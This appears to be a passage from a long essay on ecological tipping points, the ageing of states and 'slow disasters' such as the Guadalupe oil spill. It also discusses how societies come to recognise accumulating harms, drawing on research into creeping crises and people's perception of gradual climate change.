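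Without these advantages, the sign can easily mislead. A system may recover more slowly without being near a threshold. For example, if a = −0.2 in the cusp equation, the recovery rate falls from about 2.8 to 0.2 as r goes from 1 to 0, but x never jumps. The swings may also get bigger only because the weather has become more variable.

A collapse can also come without warning. If r is 0 and a very large shock pushes x down by more than 1, the system collapses even though it had been recovering quickly. If conditions worsen fast, the system may reach the threshold before enough measurements exist to reveal a trend. Even a true signal can't be used to predict when the collapse will happen, because the recovery rate shows roughly how close the threshold is but not how fast r is falling.

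Researchers cannot tell how often a warning is false from records of collapses alone, a limitation shared by accident inquiries. They also need records from systems that stayed stable. False alarms matter because preventing a shift costs money. Farmers who give up fertiliser to save a lake that was in no danger lose part of their harvest unnecessarily.

### Looking for thresholds in nature

The largest test for thresholds found few of them. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change*, reanalysed 36 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. These supplied 4,601 effect sizes, each measuring the difference between a disturbed site and an undisturbed one, such as the difference in plant growth between a heated patch of grassland and an unheated patch nearby.

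The team first checked whether the responses changed as the pressure got stronger, which they did in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses. The team then looked at how widely the responses varied, because the results should become more scattered if some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. The scatter changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only under the strongest pressure. The remaining three were consistent with a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration.

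A final test checked whether the results fell into separate clusters, which would have been stronger evidence for two different states. None of the 36 meta-analyses showed any sign of such clusters.

Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on artificial data in which they had planted thresholds. The tests usually found the thresholds in clean data, but moderate noise was enough to hide them. The researchers therefore acknowledge that their result does not show that thresholds are rare. They conclude that managers cannot set a safe limit just below a threshold that nobody can find. They also found some very large responses, more than fivefold, under even the weakest pressures. An official who assumed that everything below the threshold was safe would overlook this damage.

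In a reply published in 2021, Lade and colleagues argued that pooled data cannot overturn the extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. If 100 lakes each turn murky suddenly but at different levels of phosphorus, their average clarity will decline smoothly, and measurement errors may further blur the difference between clear and murky lakes. They also think that knowing a threshold exists can help managers even if they don't know exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, people drawing on a shared resource managed to avoid crossing a threshold once they knew it existed.

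The length of the record may matter too. The papers in a *Special feature* on long-term ecological data draw on evidence such as lake sediments and report several past cases in which ecosystems reorganised as their environment changed. Short experiments could miss such changes. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes part of the dispute to differences in scale, with some ecologists studying single reefs or forests and others looking for patterns across the planet.

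The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what to do with it. Some ecosystems clearly have thresholds, but the pooled results don't justify assuming one in a system that nobody has studied closely. Hillebrand also seems right to warn, in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, and come to see the altered ecosystem as healthy.

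### Whether states weaken with age

Historians often blame the end of a state on an invasion, a coup or a drought. If a slow loss of resilience also matters, older states should be more likely to end than younger ones. Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using 324 premodern states from a 5,000-year period.

Scheffer and colleagues borrowed their method, survival analysis, from research on human ageing. In people, the risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years. For states, researchers calculate what share of those that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. If every state were equally sturdy and only random shocks mattered, that share would be the same at every age. They found that the risk rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said in Washington State University's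 *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside events are often only triggers, and that whether they cause a collapse depends on a society's internal dynamics.

The result fits a slow loss of resilience, but it does not show that states have thresholds. A state that weakened steadily, without a threshold, would also become more likely to end as it aged. The risk may level off because states stop weakening after two centuries, or because only sturdy ones survive that long.

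The definition of an end also matters. CSER's *Key concepts*, a page by the Cambridge research centre that describes the data, says that under a strict definition a state has ended once it has lost its sovereignty and independence for more than 25 years. When the centre wrote this, it still planned to record whether each ending was a collapse, a conquest, a transformation or a change of dynasty. A peaceful merger and a famine that emptied the cities could therefore both count as endings.

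Other research gives limited support to the idea of internal decay. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming states in the Old World. States that formed after an earlier crisis lasted about 200 years, until they ran out of positions for a growing elite. Only 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. *Cliophysics* studies modern African countries. In some of them, the risk of political breakdown was high at first, then low, then high again as they aged, while others followed different patterns.

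### Slow stresses and fast triggers

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, apply the image of valleys and ridges to the whole world. They define a crisis as a sudden event, or series of events, that significantly harms many people in a relatively short time. In their model, a crisis requires both slow stresses, which build up over years or decades and make the valley shallower, and a fast trigger, which lasts days or months and pushes the system out. Sometimes the trigger is the last increment of the stress, as when a little more warming pushes part of the climate past a tipping point.

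Their main example is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks around the world had been trading opaque securities based on overvalued houses, and they owned so many of the same securities that a failure at one bank endangered the others. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers triggered the crisis. After central banks stepped in, the world economy settled into a new state of low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic.

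A polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become entangled and do more harm together than they would have done separately. The crises can share a stress or a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions set off crises in both energy and food. One crisis can also cause the next, or two can keep making each other worse.

The model is useful for sorting causes, but it has the weakness that Sussmann and Zahler found in the war model. Nobody measured the financial system's resilience in 2006, so economists could not have said how large a bankruptcy it would survive. Lehman is easy to identify as the trigger in hindsight, but to test the model, researchers would have to measure the stresses beforehand and show that similar triggers do less damage where the stresses are weaker.

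Requiring suddenness also has odd results. Lawrence and colleagues say that the Cuban Missile Crisis, the textbook fast-burning crisis, was not a crisis by their definition, because it created only the risk of a nuclear war. Slavery and imperialism do not meet the definition either, although they caused immense suffering for centuries. These systems did harm because they were stable. In the equation, x stayed at a harmful resting point.

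### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

A system may not collapse as soon as it crosses a threshold. At r = −0.39, just past the threshold, the upper resting point has gone, but almost nothing pushes x downwards near x = 0.58, so x takes about 29 units of time to fall from 0.7 to 0. At r = −0.5, the same fall takes less than 4. An observer watching x just past the threshold would see a slow decline, much like the one before it.

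Many ecosystems seem to change smoothly, especially over large regions. A forest that has become too dry for seedlings may keep its old trees for decades, and it will look healthy to visitors until those trees start to die. Because the change is smooth, people can easily overlook or deny it.

The delay gives people time to act. Suppose conditions improve from r = −0.39 to −0.3. If x is still above about 0.34, the height of the ridge at r = −0.3, the system climbs back to 0.79. If x has fallen below 0.34, the improvement comes too late, and recovery again requires r to rise above +0.385. The point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the loss, therefore comes after the threshold. How long after depends on how much they can improve conditions, and no visible change in x marks either point.

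A collapse like this can be both an event and a process. The upper state ceases to exist on a particular date, even if people discover this only decades later, but the loss itself may be gradual. This holds only for systems with a fold. Where a is negative, each small worsening in conditions does a little more damage, and no state disappears on a particular date.

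## Harm that builds up without a sudden disaster

An oil field in the Guadalupe Dunes, on the coast of central California, caused this kind of gradual damage for 38 years. The Unocal Corporation, which ran the field, thinned its very thick crude oil with diluent, a clear petroleum product similar to kerosene or diesel. Diluent leaked from corroded pipes a little at a time, rather than in a single event, and collected on top of the groundwater under the sand.

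### The Guadalupe spill

In *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal* (2001), the sociologist Thomas Beamish reports that estimates of the total spilled at Guadalupe range from Unocal's 8.5 million gallons to the regulators' 20 million. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled between 10.1 and 10.8 million gallons of crude oil after running aground off Alaska in 1989. By Unocal's estimate, Guadalupe was the smaller of the two spills, though Beamish calls it the largest oil spill in American history. The Deepwater Horizon well released far more than either in 2010.

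The two estimates for the Exxon Valdez spill differ by about 7%, while the highest figure for Guadalupe is more than double the lowest. Investigators can subtract the oil left in a tanker from its known cargo, but at Guadalupe they had to work out decades of leakage from what they found underground. Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal Pledges to Clean Up Big Guadalupe Spill* reports that the company acknowledged that 1% or less of the 23 million barrels of diluent it had used might have leaked. One percent would be about 9.7 million gallons, almost as much as the Exxon Valdez lost.

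The Guadalupe field leaked an average of 600 to 1,400 gallons a day over 38 years. In 1992 another Unocal pipe burst at Pirates Cove, in the same county, and spilled 6,000 gallons of crude oil into the sea and onto a popular beach. The oil killed 20,000 young salmon, the beach closed for a long time, and people found 62 dead seabirds. Nobody doubted that this was an oil spill, yet at its average rate the Guadalupe field leaked as much every four to ten days.

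The American ocean agency, NOAA, lists spills by date and files the Guadalupe Beach spill under 14 April 1994. But its entry, *Guadalupe Beach; Guadalupe, California*, describes a constant release over many years and notes that Unocal had stopped injecting diluent by 1990.

The people who worked on the field knew that it leaked. Lounsbury (2003), reviewing Beamish's book *Silent Spill*, explains that they long saw the leaks as a routine part of the business. Such attitudes were not new in the oil industry. Beamish quotes a historian's account of the early oil boom, when a gusher stood for progress and well owners would turn one on to entertain investors.

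By the 1980s the damage was harder to miss, but the workers' livelihoods depended on the field staying open, and they could tell themselves that reporting a spill was the managers' job. Beamish (2000), in *Accumulating trouble*, calls the resulting secrecy a culture of silence. The secrecy lasted until February 1990, when an employee informed the authorities. In 1992 a second informer told them where to find documents that proved a cover-up.

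Regulators relied on companies to report their own spills, and Unocal did not report its spill at the Guadalupe oil field. No agency had clear authority over the spill until the 1990s, and officials paid little attention to oil spills in general until 1990, when Congress passed a law on them in response to the Exxon Valdez spill. Beamish (2002) describes in *Silent Spill* how the regulators who visited the field, the workers and the people who used the beach all took the sight and smell of petroleum as normal. The national press ran nine stories on Guadalupe in the same years that it ran 504 on the Exxon Valdez.

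This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers gradually came to accept damaged seals. When a shuttle breaks apart, everyone has to reexamine what they had accepted, but nothing comparable happened at Guadalupe in 38 years.

The Guadalupe spill is less clearly a disaster. The diluent fouled groundwater, dunes and a beach, and commercial fishing from the shore ended because the fish smelled of petroleum. But few people in the county said it had seriously harmed their health, and no town stopped functioning. The case shows that a very large spill can build up without a sudden event, but it is weaker evidence that a disaster can.

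Avila Beach, a small resort in the same county, is a better example. About 400,000 gallons of crude oil, diesel and gasoline from Unocal's operations had collected under the town. The discovery destroyed property values and drove away the tourists the town depended on. The state eventually forced Unocal to buy most of downtown and dig up the whole centre. People would have called it a disaster if an earthquake had left the town in that condition.

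### Disasters with no clear beginning or end

The sociologist Kai Erikson studied a West Virginia valley where a coal-waste dam had failed and killed 125 people. In his book about it, *Everything in Its Path* (1976), he suggested identifying disasters by their effect on people. Any event or lasting condition that traumatised people on a large scale would count as a disaster, whether it took a minute or a generation.

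Erikson later concentrated on toxic disasters, which he wrote "contaminate rather than merely damage" (quoted in The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble*). A plane crash is a technological disaster but not a toxic one, because the wreckage stays where it fell. After a chemical spill, people don't know where the poison is, so they fear it everywhere, including in their own bodies. Such a disaster may begin on a known date, but Erikson thought it never properly ends, because nobody can say for certain that the danger is over. *A Newer Species of Trouble* applies the idea to the Los Angeles fires, which started suddenly and left toxic residues.

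One of Erikson's cases has neither a clear beginning nor a clear end. Kirkus Reviews' *A New Species of Trouble* describes an indigenous community in Ontario that faced relocation by the Canadian government and also discovered that mercury was contaminating its river. The mercury had been there for years before anyone told the people who ate the fish. Both the mercury and the move harmed the community, and it would be very hard to say how much of its distress came from each.

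Erikson's test awkwardly implies that a hidden contamination becomes a disaster only when somebody finds it, because people who do not know that they are being poisoned are not traumatised by it. The test may also measure reactions to institutions rather than to the contamination. Beamish found that residents near Guadalupe talked less about what diluent might do to their health than about Unocal's denials and the state's slowness. They hardly ever mentioned the spill without bringing up the company's other leaks. This supports Erikson's view that contamination destroys people's trust in institutions. However, nine of the 16 community members whom Beamish interviewed were environmental activists, so their anger may not have been typical of the county.

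In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon described harm that happens gradually, out of sight and "dispersed across time and space", almost the opposite of Fritz's "concentrated in time and space". Nixon's examples include deforestation and soil erosion in Kenya, where women in the Green Belt Movement planted trees to hold the soil. He thought slow violence mostly harms the poor, who have the least power to draw attention to it.

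The geographer Thom Davies objected to the phrase "out of sight". In Freetown, a mostly Black community among the petrochemical plants of Louisiana, he found that residents noticed the effects of pollution every day, so it was out of sight only to people who lived elsewhere. The same was partly true at Guadalupe, where surfers and oil workers could smell the petroleum.

The word "violence" also implies that somebody is responsible, which "disaster" does not. This is useful when a company has hidden its leaks for decades. But responsibility for slow harm is often hard to establish. In Curtis Bay, an industrial neighbourhood of Baltimore, residents with serious illnesses could not show whether their old jobs, living near the factories or something else had caused them. A study of the whole neighbourhood might show that people there fall ill more often than people elsewhere, without showing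 which factory made any particular resident ill.

The historian Scott Gabriel Knowles uses "slow disaster" to mean a long process that begins before the event people usually call the disaster and continues for generations. On this view, the night New Orleans flooded in 2005 was one moment in a disaster that also includes the decades in which engineers built and neglected the levees and the years in which families who had left could not afford to return.

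The anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith made a similar argument about Peru. On 31 May 1970 an earthquake struck the north of the country and set off an avalanche that buried the town of Yungay. About 70,000 people died in total. Oliver-Smith called it a five-hundred-year earthquake because he traced the deaths to the Spanish conquest. Before the conquest, people in the Andes had spread their settlements over different altitudes, built light roofs and kept large stores of food. The Spanish moved them into dense towns on the valley floors, with narrow streets and heavy tiled roofs that killed people when the walls gave way.

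Oliver-Smith's account, like the Pressure and Release model, is mainly about a slow build-up. It still allows the disaster to be dated to 31 May 1970, just as Turner could trace the causes of Aberfan back decades and still date the disaster to a Friday in October. In Erikson's contaminated towns, by contrast, the loss itself is drawn out. Cases like Avila Beach are the hardest for the old definition, because both the build-up and the loss were slow, with no trigger between them.

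### The case for leaving slow harms out

Disaster researchers had a reason for caring about suddenness, which was that people behave differently in a sudden disaster. Quarantelli listed several ways in which a disaster differs from an everyday emergency such as a house fire:

- People, supplies and messages pour into the area from all sides, and a fire chief has to work with many groups he has never dealt with before.
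- Everyone loses some independence, and may have to take orders from bodies that did not exist a week earlier.
- New rules of behaviour appear. Rescuers may destroy property to reach survivors, and ambulance crews may care less about speed than about sharing patients fairly among the hospitals.
- The line between public and private property blurs, as officials take over trucks and buildings without the usual legal process.

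A theory of disaster can explain these changes because they occur together and in many kinds of sudden disaster. None of them occurred at Guadalupe while the diluent was leaking. Contamination even seems to divide people. After a flood, neighbours and strangers usually help generously, but people in a contaminated town often quarrel over whether the harm is real and who is exaggerating it. Someone who wants to exclude slow harms from the field can therefore cite Erikson's towns as evidence.

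Another worry is that counting slow harms as disasters makes the word too broad. Sociologists can say many things that are true of most floods, explosions and earthquakes, but it is much harder to find anything that is also true of famines, air pollution and poverty, except that they all hurt people. If "disaster" covers every serious harm, calling something a disaster explains nothing about it. On this view, slow harms are social or ecological problems, and other researchers should study them.

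Quarantelli was not very strict about this. He gave Love Canal and Times Beach, two American communities contaminated by toxic waste, as examples of the slower disasters to expect in future. He was firmer about excluding wars, riots and terrorism, partly because many of them last much longer than a typical disaster, but mainly because someone in them intends to do harm.

In *On the Temporal Definition of Disasters* (2016), the sociologist Eric Hsu agreed that a definition of disaster can become so broad that it is meaningless, but he thought researchers could avoid this by distinguishing kinds of disaster by their tempo. His framework includes both disruptions that are focused in time and disruptions that are diffuse. A researcher could then say that emergency crews converge on focused disasters without claiming that they converge on droughts. Similarly, doctors call both heart attacks and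 diabetes diseases but don't expect them to run the same course.

Hsu's answer shows that a wide category can be coherent, but not that it is useful. It would be useful only if focused and diffuse disasters had something important in common, and the best candidate is vulnerability. The same people often lose the most in both floods and droughts, for the same reasons, such as having no savings and living on the worst land.

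Katsuya Yamori and James Goltz argued in *Disasters without Borders* (2021) that slow harms should count as disasters. If disasters have to be quick and local, they argued, the coronavirus pandemic and climate change don't qualify, and a field that leaves out the largest disruptions of its time has defined its subject too narrowly.

A defender of the old definition can reply that excluding poverty doesn't belittle it, because a threat can be enormous and still belong to another field. This reply is fair for climate change but weaker for the pandemic, which lasted for years and still produced much of the behaviour on Quarantelli's list. Strangers accepted new rules about how close they could stand, people lost a great deal of freedom of action, and in March 2020 the Spanish government put private hospitals under public control.

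Guadalupe also went through a phase like this, long after the leaking began. Once officials knew how big the spill was, they began to treat it as an emergency, although the diluent was moving no faster than before. The US Coast Guard, the state's fish and game department and Unocal set up a joint emergency command. The Coast Guard used its powers under the 1990 law to bypass local permits and make Unocal dig up the beach. Outsiders arrived with trucks and floodlights, and local people lost control over what happened.

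The emergency behaviour that interested Quarantelli depends partly on how fast the harm arrives and partly on how people respond to it. Researchers who want to understand this behaviour are right to study the occasions when it occurs, but those occasions don't correspond exactly to sudden disasters. These researchers also have no reason to object if colleagues who study vulnerability use a wider category. A field can continue without agreeing on a key term, as anthropology has done with "culture", for which two anthropologists once counted 164 definitions.

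Outside universities the word "disaster" matters more, because money can depend on it. The United Church of Christ's *Defining "Technology-Caused Disaster"*, a guide for church relief workers, explains that public funds would not be available without official recognition, such as a disaster declaration by the president. Everyone can see when a rail car overturns and spills chemicals, but people may not be sure there has been a disaster when low-level contamination builds up over years from many sources. Research definitions do not bind governments, but a government that also expects disasters to be sudden will leave out the same victims as those definitions do.

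### Events that change societies

A third position is that disasters are events, but that "event" needs a different definition. In *Rethinking Disasters as Events*, Gil (2017) agrees with most sociologists today that disasters grow out of ordinary social conditions. But she thinks that by treating disasters as normal occurrences, her colleagues now overlook how a disaster can change a society. She uses the definition of an event from historical sociology, which is a sequence of occurrences that transforms society.

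The best-known version of this idea comes from the historian William Sewell, who used the fall of the Bastille as his example. On 14 July 1789 a crowd captured a fortress in Paris that held seven prisoners. France had seen riots before, but over the following days politicians in the National Assembly came to describe this one as an act of the sovereign people, which gave "revolution" its modern meaning. Sewell counts the whole sequence as the event, from the unrest before 14 July to the arguments after it. He required that people at the time recognise an event as important and that it have a lasting effect on social structures.

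An earthquake can qualify in the same way. After one destroyed the Chilean city of Chillán in January 1939, the government used the reconstruction law to set up a state development corporation, which later directed much of the country's industry. The shaking was over in minutes, but in Gil's sense the event also includes the conditions it arose from and the decisions that followed, so a historian would have to study several years to see all of it.

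Under this definition, an event can have a long history and still be a turning point, so there is no need to choose between a sudden shock and a long process. The definition also gives a reason, other than the amount of oil spilled, to treat the Exxon Valdez and Guadalupe spills differently. The Exxon Valdez accident led to a new law that changed how regulators dealt with oil spills across the country, including the one at Guadalupe. The Guadalupe spill closed one oil field, and Unocal paid $43.8 million to settle a civil suit in 1998, but the spill changed the law much less.

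However, the definition measures a disaster's historical importance, not how much harm it does. A famine that kills a million people but leaves the same landlords and government in place would not count as an event. Nor would a slow poisoning that nobody noticed, because Sewell counts something as an event only if people recognise it at the time. The definition suits Gil's question about social change, but identifying great losses requires a different one.

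### Catastrophe as things going on

Posner thinks the harm in a catastrophe has to seem like a break with what came before. The German critic Walter Benjamin took nearly the opposite view in the 1930s, writing in notes for an unfinished book on nineteenth-century Paris that the catastrophe is that things go on as they are.

In *On the Concept of History* (1940), Walter Benjamin imagines an angel facing the past. Where people see a chain of separate events, the angel sees a single catastrophe that keeps piling up wreckage. A storm, which Benjamin says is what people call progress, drives the angel backwards into the future. He meant that history looks like steady improvement with occasional disasters only to those who benefit from it. For the people it crushes, the normal course of things is itself harmful. An interruption might save them, and elsewhere he compared revolution to passengers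 pulling a train's emergency brake.

Benjamin's idea describes some cases better than disaster research does. Under a definition that requires a break, for example, the revolts against slavery would count as a catastrophe but slavery itself would not. However, if all of history is one catastrophe, the word can't be used to distinguish a famine year from the better year after it, which a government needs to do when deciding what to prevent. His remark is better read as a warning about where people look for harm than as a definition.

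In *The Future as Catastrophe*, Eva Horn, a literary scholar in Vienna, describes climate change as a "catastrophe without event." It will happen if people keep living as they do now, without a comet or a war, and it won't happen on any particular day. This makes it very hard to imagine, and Horn studies novels and films because they give such futures a shape that people can picture. That shape can be misleading, as in *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), where an ice age arrives within days and freezes New York. Someone who expects climate change to look like that may take an ordinary summer, slightly hotter than the last, as a sign that it hasn't started.

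The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy wants people to take such a future as seriously as an event with a date. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. They picture the future as many branching paths, only one of which leads to the catastrophe, so they can always hope to avoid it. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as fixed and ask what they would do now if they were certain it would happen.

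To illustrate this, Dupuy retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah has warned his neighbours about the flood for years and nobody has listened. One day he puts on mourning clothes and tells them he is grieving for them because they will all die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy will turn out false.

The parable also raises an obvious problem. If the flood is fixed, trying to stop it is pointless, and if people do stop it, it was never fixed and they acted on a false belief. Dupuy answers that the catastrophe has to stay in the future that people regard as fixed, but as an accident that could happen however careful they are. He is thinking of nuclear deterrence, which in his view keeps the peace only while both sides believe that a war could start by accident, so the danger must never disappear completely.

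This ingenious answer suits nuclear war, which would begin on a particular day, but it is harder to apply to a catastrophe of Horn's kind. A date can help when a slow process will destroy a particular thing. For example, a council on an eroding coast might announce that the sea will reach the main road in 2040, and then plan as if the road were already lost. But no single date would be right for antibiotic resistance. If doctors named 2040 and that year turned out only slightly worse than 2039, people might conclude that the doctors had been wrong about the danger, even though their only mistake was to give it a date.

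### Slow disasters and chronic social problems

A sceptic can ask what the term "slow disaster" adds to "chronic social problem". Poverty, bad housing and polluted air were familiar subjects long before anyone called them disasters, and economists and public health researchers have good methods for studying them.

The word may also do harm, because it suggests an emergency, and emergency methods are often wrong for slow damage. When the Coast Guard took over at Guadalupe, local environmental campaigners opposed its plan, and one told Beamish they feared that treating a chronic problem as an emergency might do more damage in the long run than the diluent. Officials also declare emergencies over, and public attention then moves on, while a chronic problem needs a budget every year. The sceptic can add that if people can take a harm seriously only once someone has called it a disaster, it would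 be better to change that attitude than to change the definition of "disaster".

Defenders of the term usually reply that it connects things people would otherwise treat separately. Knowles's version links a flood to the neglected levees before it and the lost homes after it, which "chronic social problem" does not do. But a historian can make the same connections by writing about the build-up and the aftermath, so this reply doesn't show that anyone needs a new term.

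Some slow harms only persist, while others accumulate. Suppose that a fifth of the families in a town have been poor for 40 years. If they all had enough money next year, much of the harm would stop, though some damage would remain, such as poor health in people who went hungry as children. At the Guadalupe oil field, each year's leak added to all the earlier ones. Fixing every pipe in 1960 would have left a fairly small pool of diluent underground, while the same repairs in 1985 would have left a huge one. A year's delay adds about a year of harm when the harm only persists, but when it accumulates, the delay also makes everything that comes afterwards harder to repair.

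Harm can be called a slow disaster if it would remain after its cause stopped. By this test, a polluted aquifer and an eroding coast are slow disasters. Traffic noise mostly is not, however many people it bothers, because the noise stops when the traffic does. Poverty is partly one, since some of its effects last for the rest of a person's life. "Accumulating harm" would probably be a clearer name for researchers to use.

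Accumulated harm may stay small or affect nobody, so it is a disaster only if it seriously disrupts a community's life, as it did at Avila Beach and mostly did not at Guadalupe. Accumulation also explains why stopping the cause may not be enough to end the harm. Unocal had stopped using diluent at Guadalupe by 1990, but the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field*, which counts at least 80 underground plumes there, still lists the clean-up as in progress.

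## How a slow accumulation comes to be recognised as a catastrophe

Officials began to treat the Guadalupe spill as an emergency only after Unocal had stopped using diluent. The harm had been growing for almost four decades before people in authority recognised it. In a sudden disaster, people recognise the harm almost as soon as it occurs. People on the coasts struck by the 2004 tsunami knew at once that it was a catastrophe, and the rest of the world knew within hours. When harm accumulates gradually, recognition can come decades late, and some people may recognise the harm long before others.

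### The threat and the attention paid to it

Boin and colleagues include this gap in their definition of a creeping crisis. Such a crisis threatens either widely shared social values or systems that keep people alive, and it can develop across different places as well as over time. There are early signs, but attention is uneven and the response is weak.

Many disaster researchers treat a crisis as a real danger, such as a flood, that exists whatever anyone thinks of it. Others say there is a crisis only when people share a sense that something they value is under urgent threat. Boin and colleagues' definition combines these older ideas as two separate variables, development and attention. Development is how far the threat has grown and how fast it is growing. Attention is how seriously people take it, which can differ between citizens, experts, journalists and politicians.

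AIDS is one of Boin and colleagues' examples. The disease hit gay men, drug users and members of minorities especially hard, and for years American politicians did not mention it. Boin and colleagues date the change to 1985, when the film star Rock Hudson died of AIDS and the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis.

The threat had developed long before that. The virus that causes AIDS was spreading in the United States in the 1970s. Because infected people usually stay well for years, the number of patients at any time reflected how far the virus had spread several years earlier. In June 1981 the federal Centers for Disease Control reported a rare pneumonia in five young gay men in Los Angeles. By January 1986 doctors had reported more than 16,000 cases of AIDS, and about half of those patients had died.

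The threat from AIDS grew for years before most people paid attention, and it kept growing afterwards. Gay men in New York founded an organisation to help patients in January 1982, when only a few hundred Americans had a diagnosis. President Reagan first discussed AIDS in public in September 1985, in answer to a reporter. The actor Rock Hudson had announced his illness that July and was still alive, so his announcement may have done more than his death to draw attention to the disease. Yearly deaths kept rising for another decade and fell sharply only when doctors began to combine several drugs in 1996.

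Boin and colleagues wonder how many lives earlier recognition of AIDS might have saved, but nobody can give a reliable number. Scientists did not isolate HIV until 1983, and no blood test was available until 1985, so a government that had declared an emergency in 1982 could not have cured anyone or even told people whether they were infected. But it could have warned people sooner about sex and shared needles, and pressed blood banks to turn away high-risk donors.

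Attention to a threat often jumps because of an event that hardly changes the threat itself. On 18 September 2019 a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a Dutch lawyer representing a witness against the leader of a criminal gang, in front of his house in Amsterdam. Experts had warned for years about the violence of Dutch drug gangs and the effect of their money on public institutions, but politicians had not made organised crime a priority. The day after the murder, politicians said they were shocked and called for action, though the gangs were probably no more powerful than they had been a week earlier. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event like this, which draws the attention of the public and politicians to the same problem at once.

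Politicians have reasons to put off acknowledging a slow threat. According to Boin and colleagues, a leader who acknowledges one also takes responsibility for it, and people will ask why nobody acted earlier. The leader may have no solution to offer, or may expect the worst to come after leaving office. Treating a symptom can also make attention fade. If a hospital gets rid of a superbug on one ward, the local paper will stop writing about it, even though doctors still prescribe antibiotics just as carelessly.

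Early recognition can also be a mistake. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations in December, after some of the people vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. Boin and colleagues warn that a government that takes harsh measures while a threat is still uncertain may quickly lose the public's trust, which it will need if the next threat is real.

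Their definition is poorly suited to explaining why slow threats are so often neglected, because it requires an inadequate response and so excludes slow threats that governments handle well. It would exclude ozone depletion, for example. Industrial chemicals had been thinning the ozone layer for years when governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of them, and the layer is now slowly recovering. A researcher who studies only creeping crises will always find neglect, just as an inquiry that studies only accidents will nearly always find warnings. To learn what causes the neglect, researchers would have to compare neglected threats such as AIDS with well-handled ones such as ozone depletion.

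### Why people miss gradual change

People may also overlook a slow change because each year looks much like the few before it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and counted how many in each county mentioned the weather each week.

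They then compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Some counties had warmed a good deal since then, while others had warmed little or even cooled, so the researchers could check whether people commented less on an unusual temperature after several years of it. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

Unusually low temperatures in cold weather made people post more about the weather, as did unusually high temperatures in hot, humid weather. But in counties where the unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, the extra posts disappeared. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the period two to four years earlier counts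 most.

People might stop commenting on the temperature because it no longer bothers them, for instance if they have bought air conditioners. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had apparently stopped remarking on temperatures that continued to make them unhappy.

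A moving standard of this kind can hide a large change. Suppose a county warms steadily by 0.5°C a decade. After 60 years it is 3°C hotter than at the start but only 0.25°C hotter than five years earlier, and people there would have found the same small difference in almost any year. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to projections of this century's climate under very high emissions. Compared with what people would have come to expect, the average year was only slightly warm, and about a quarter of years seemed cool.

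However, people may stop posting about hot summers and still know that summers have become hotter. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to. It gives good reason to doubt that rising temperatures alone will alert people, but it does not show that people would fail to recognise a disaster caused by rising temperatures.

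If people miss gradual change because it contains no obvious break, they might take it more seriously when it is presented as if it had one. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this on 799 Americans in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. They described an invented town with cold winters, where people skated on the lake. Some participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

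Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 among people who saw the lake graph and 6.6 among people who saw the temperatures. The difference was clear but not huge, because ratings varied widely within each group. A randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures roughly 60% of the time. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

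In another experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph thought it contained a point of sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The researchers had generated all the graphs with a constant rate of change, so neither kind contained such a point. Their explanation is that a warm winter on a temperature graph can pass for ordinary variation, while a lake graph shifts from a long run of frozen winters to a run of unfrozen ones, which looks like a sudden change. A statistical model they programmed to detect sudden shifts produced the same error.

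The result also held for five real lakes, with averages of 7.8 and 6.7. The final version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

People may also have reacted to the thought of losing their skating. When Liu and colleagues relabelled the lake graph "above 29°F" and "below 29°F", the change made some difference if the trend was hard to see, but little if it was clear. A more serious limitation is that participants saw 80 years of data at once, in a study that took about two minutes. People who live beside a lake see one winter a year, and by the time the lake has stopped freezing they may have got used to that too. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the town had suffered a disaster or what to do about it.

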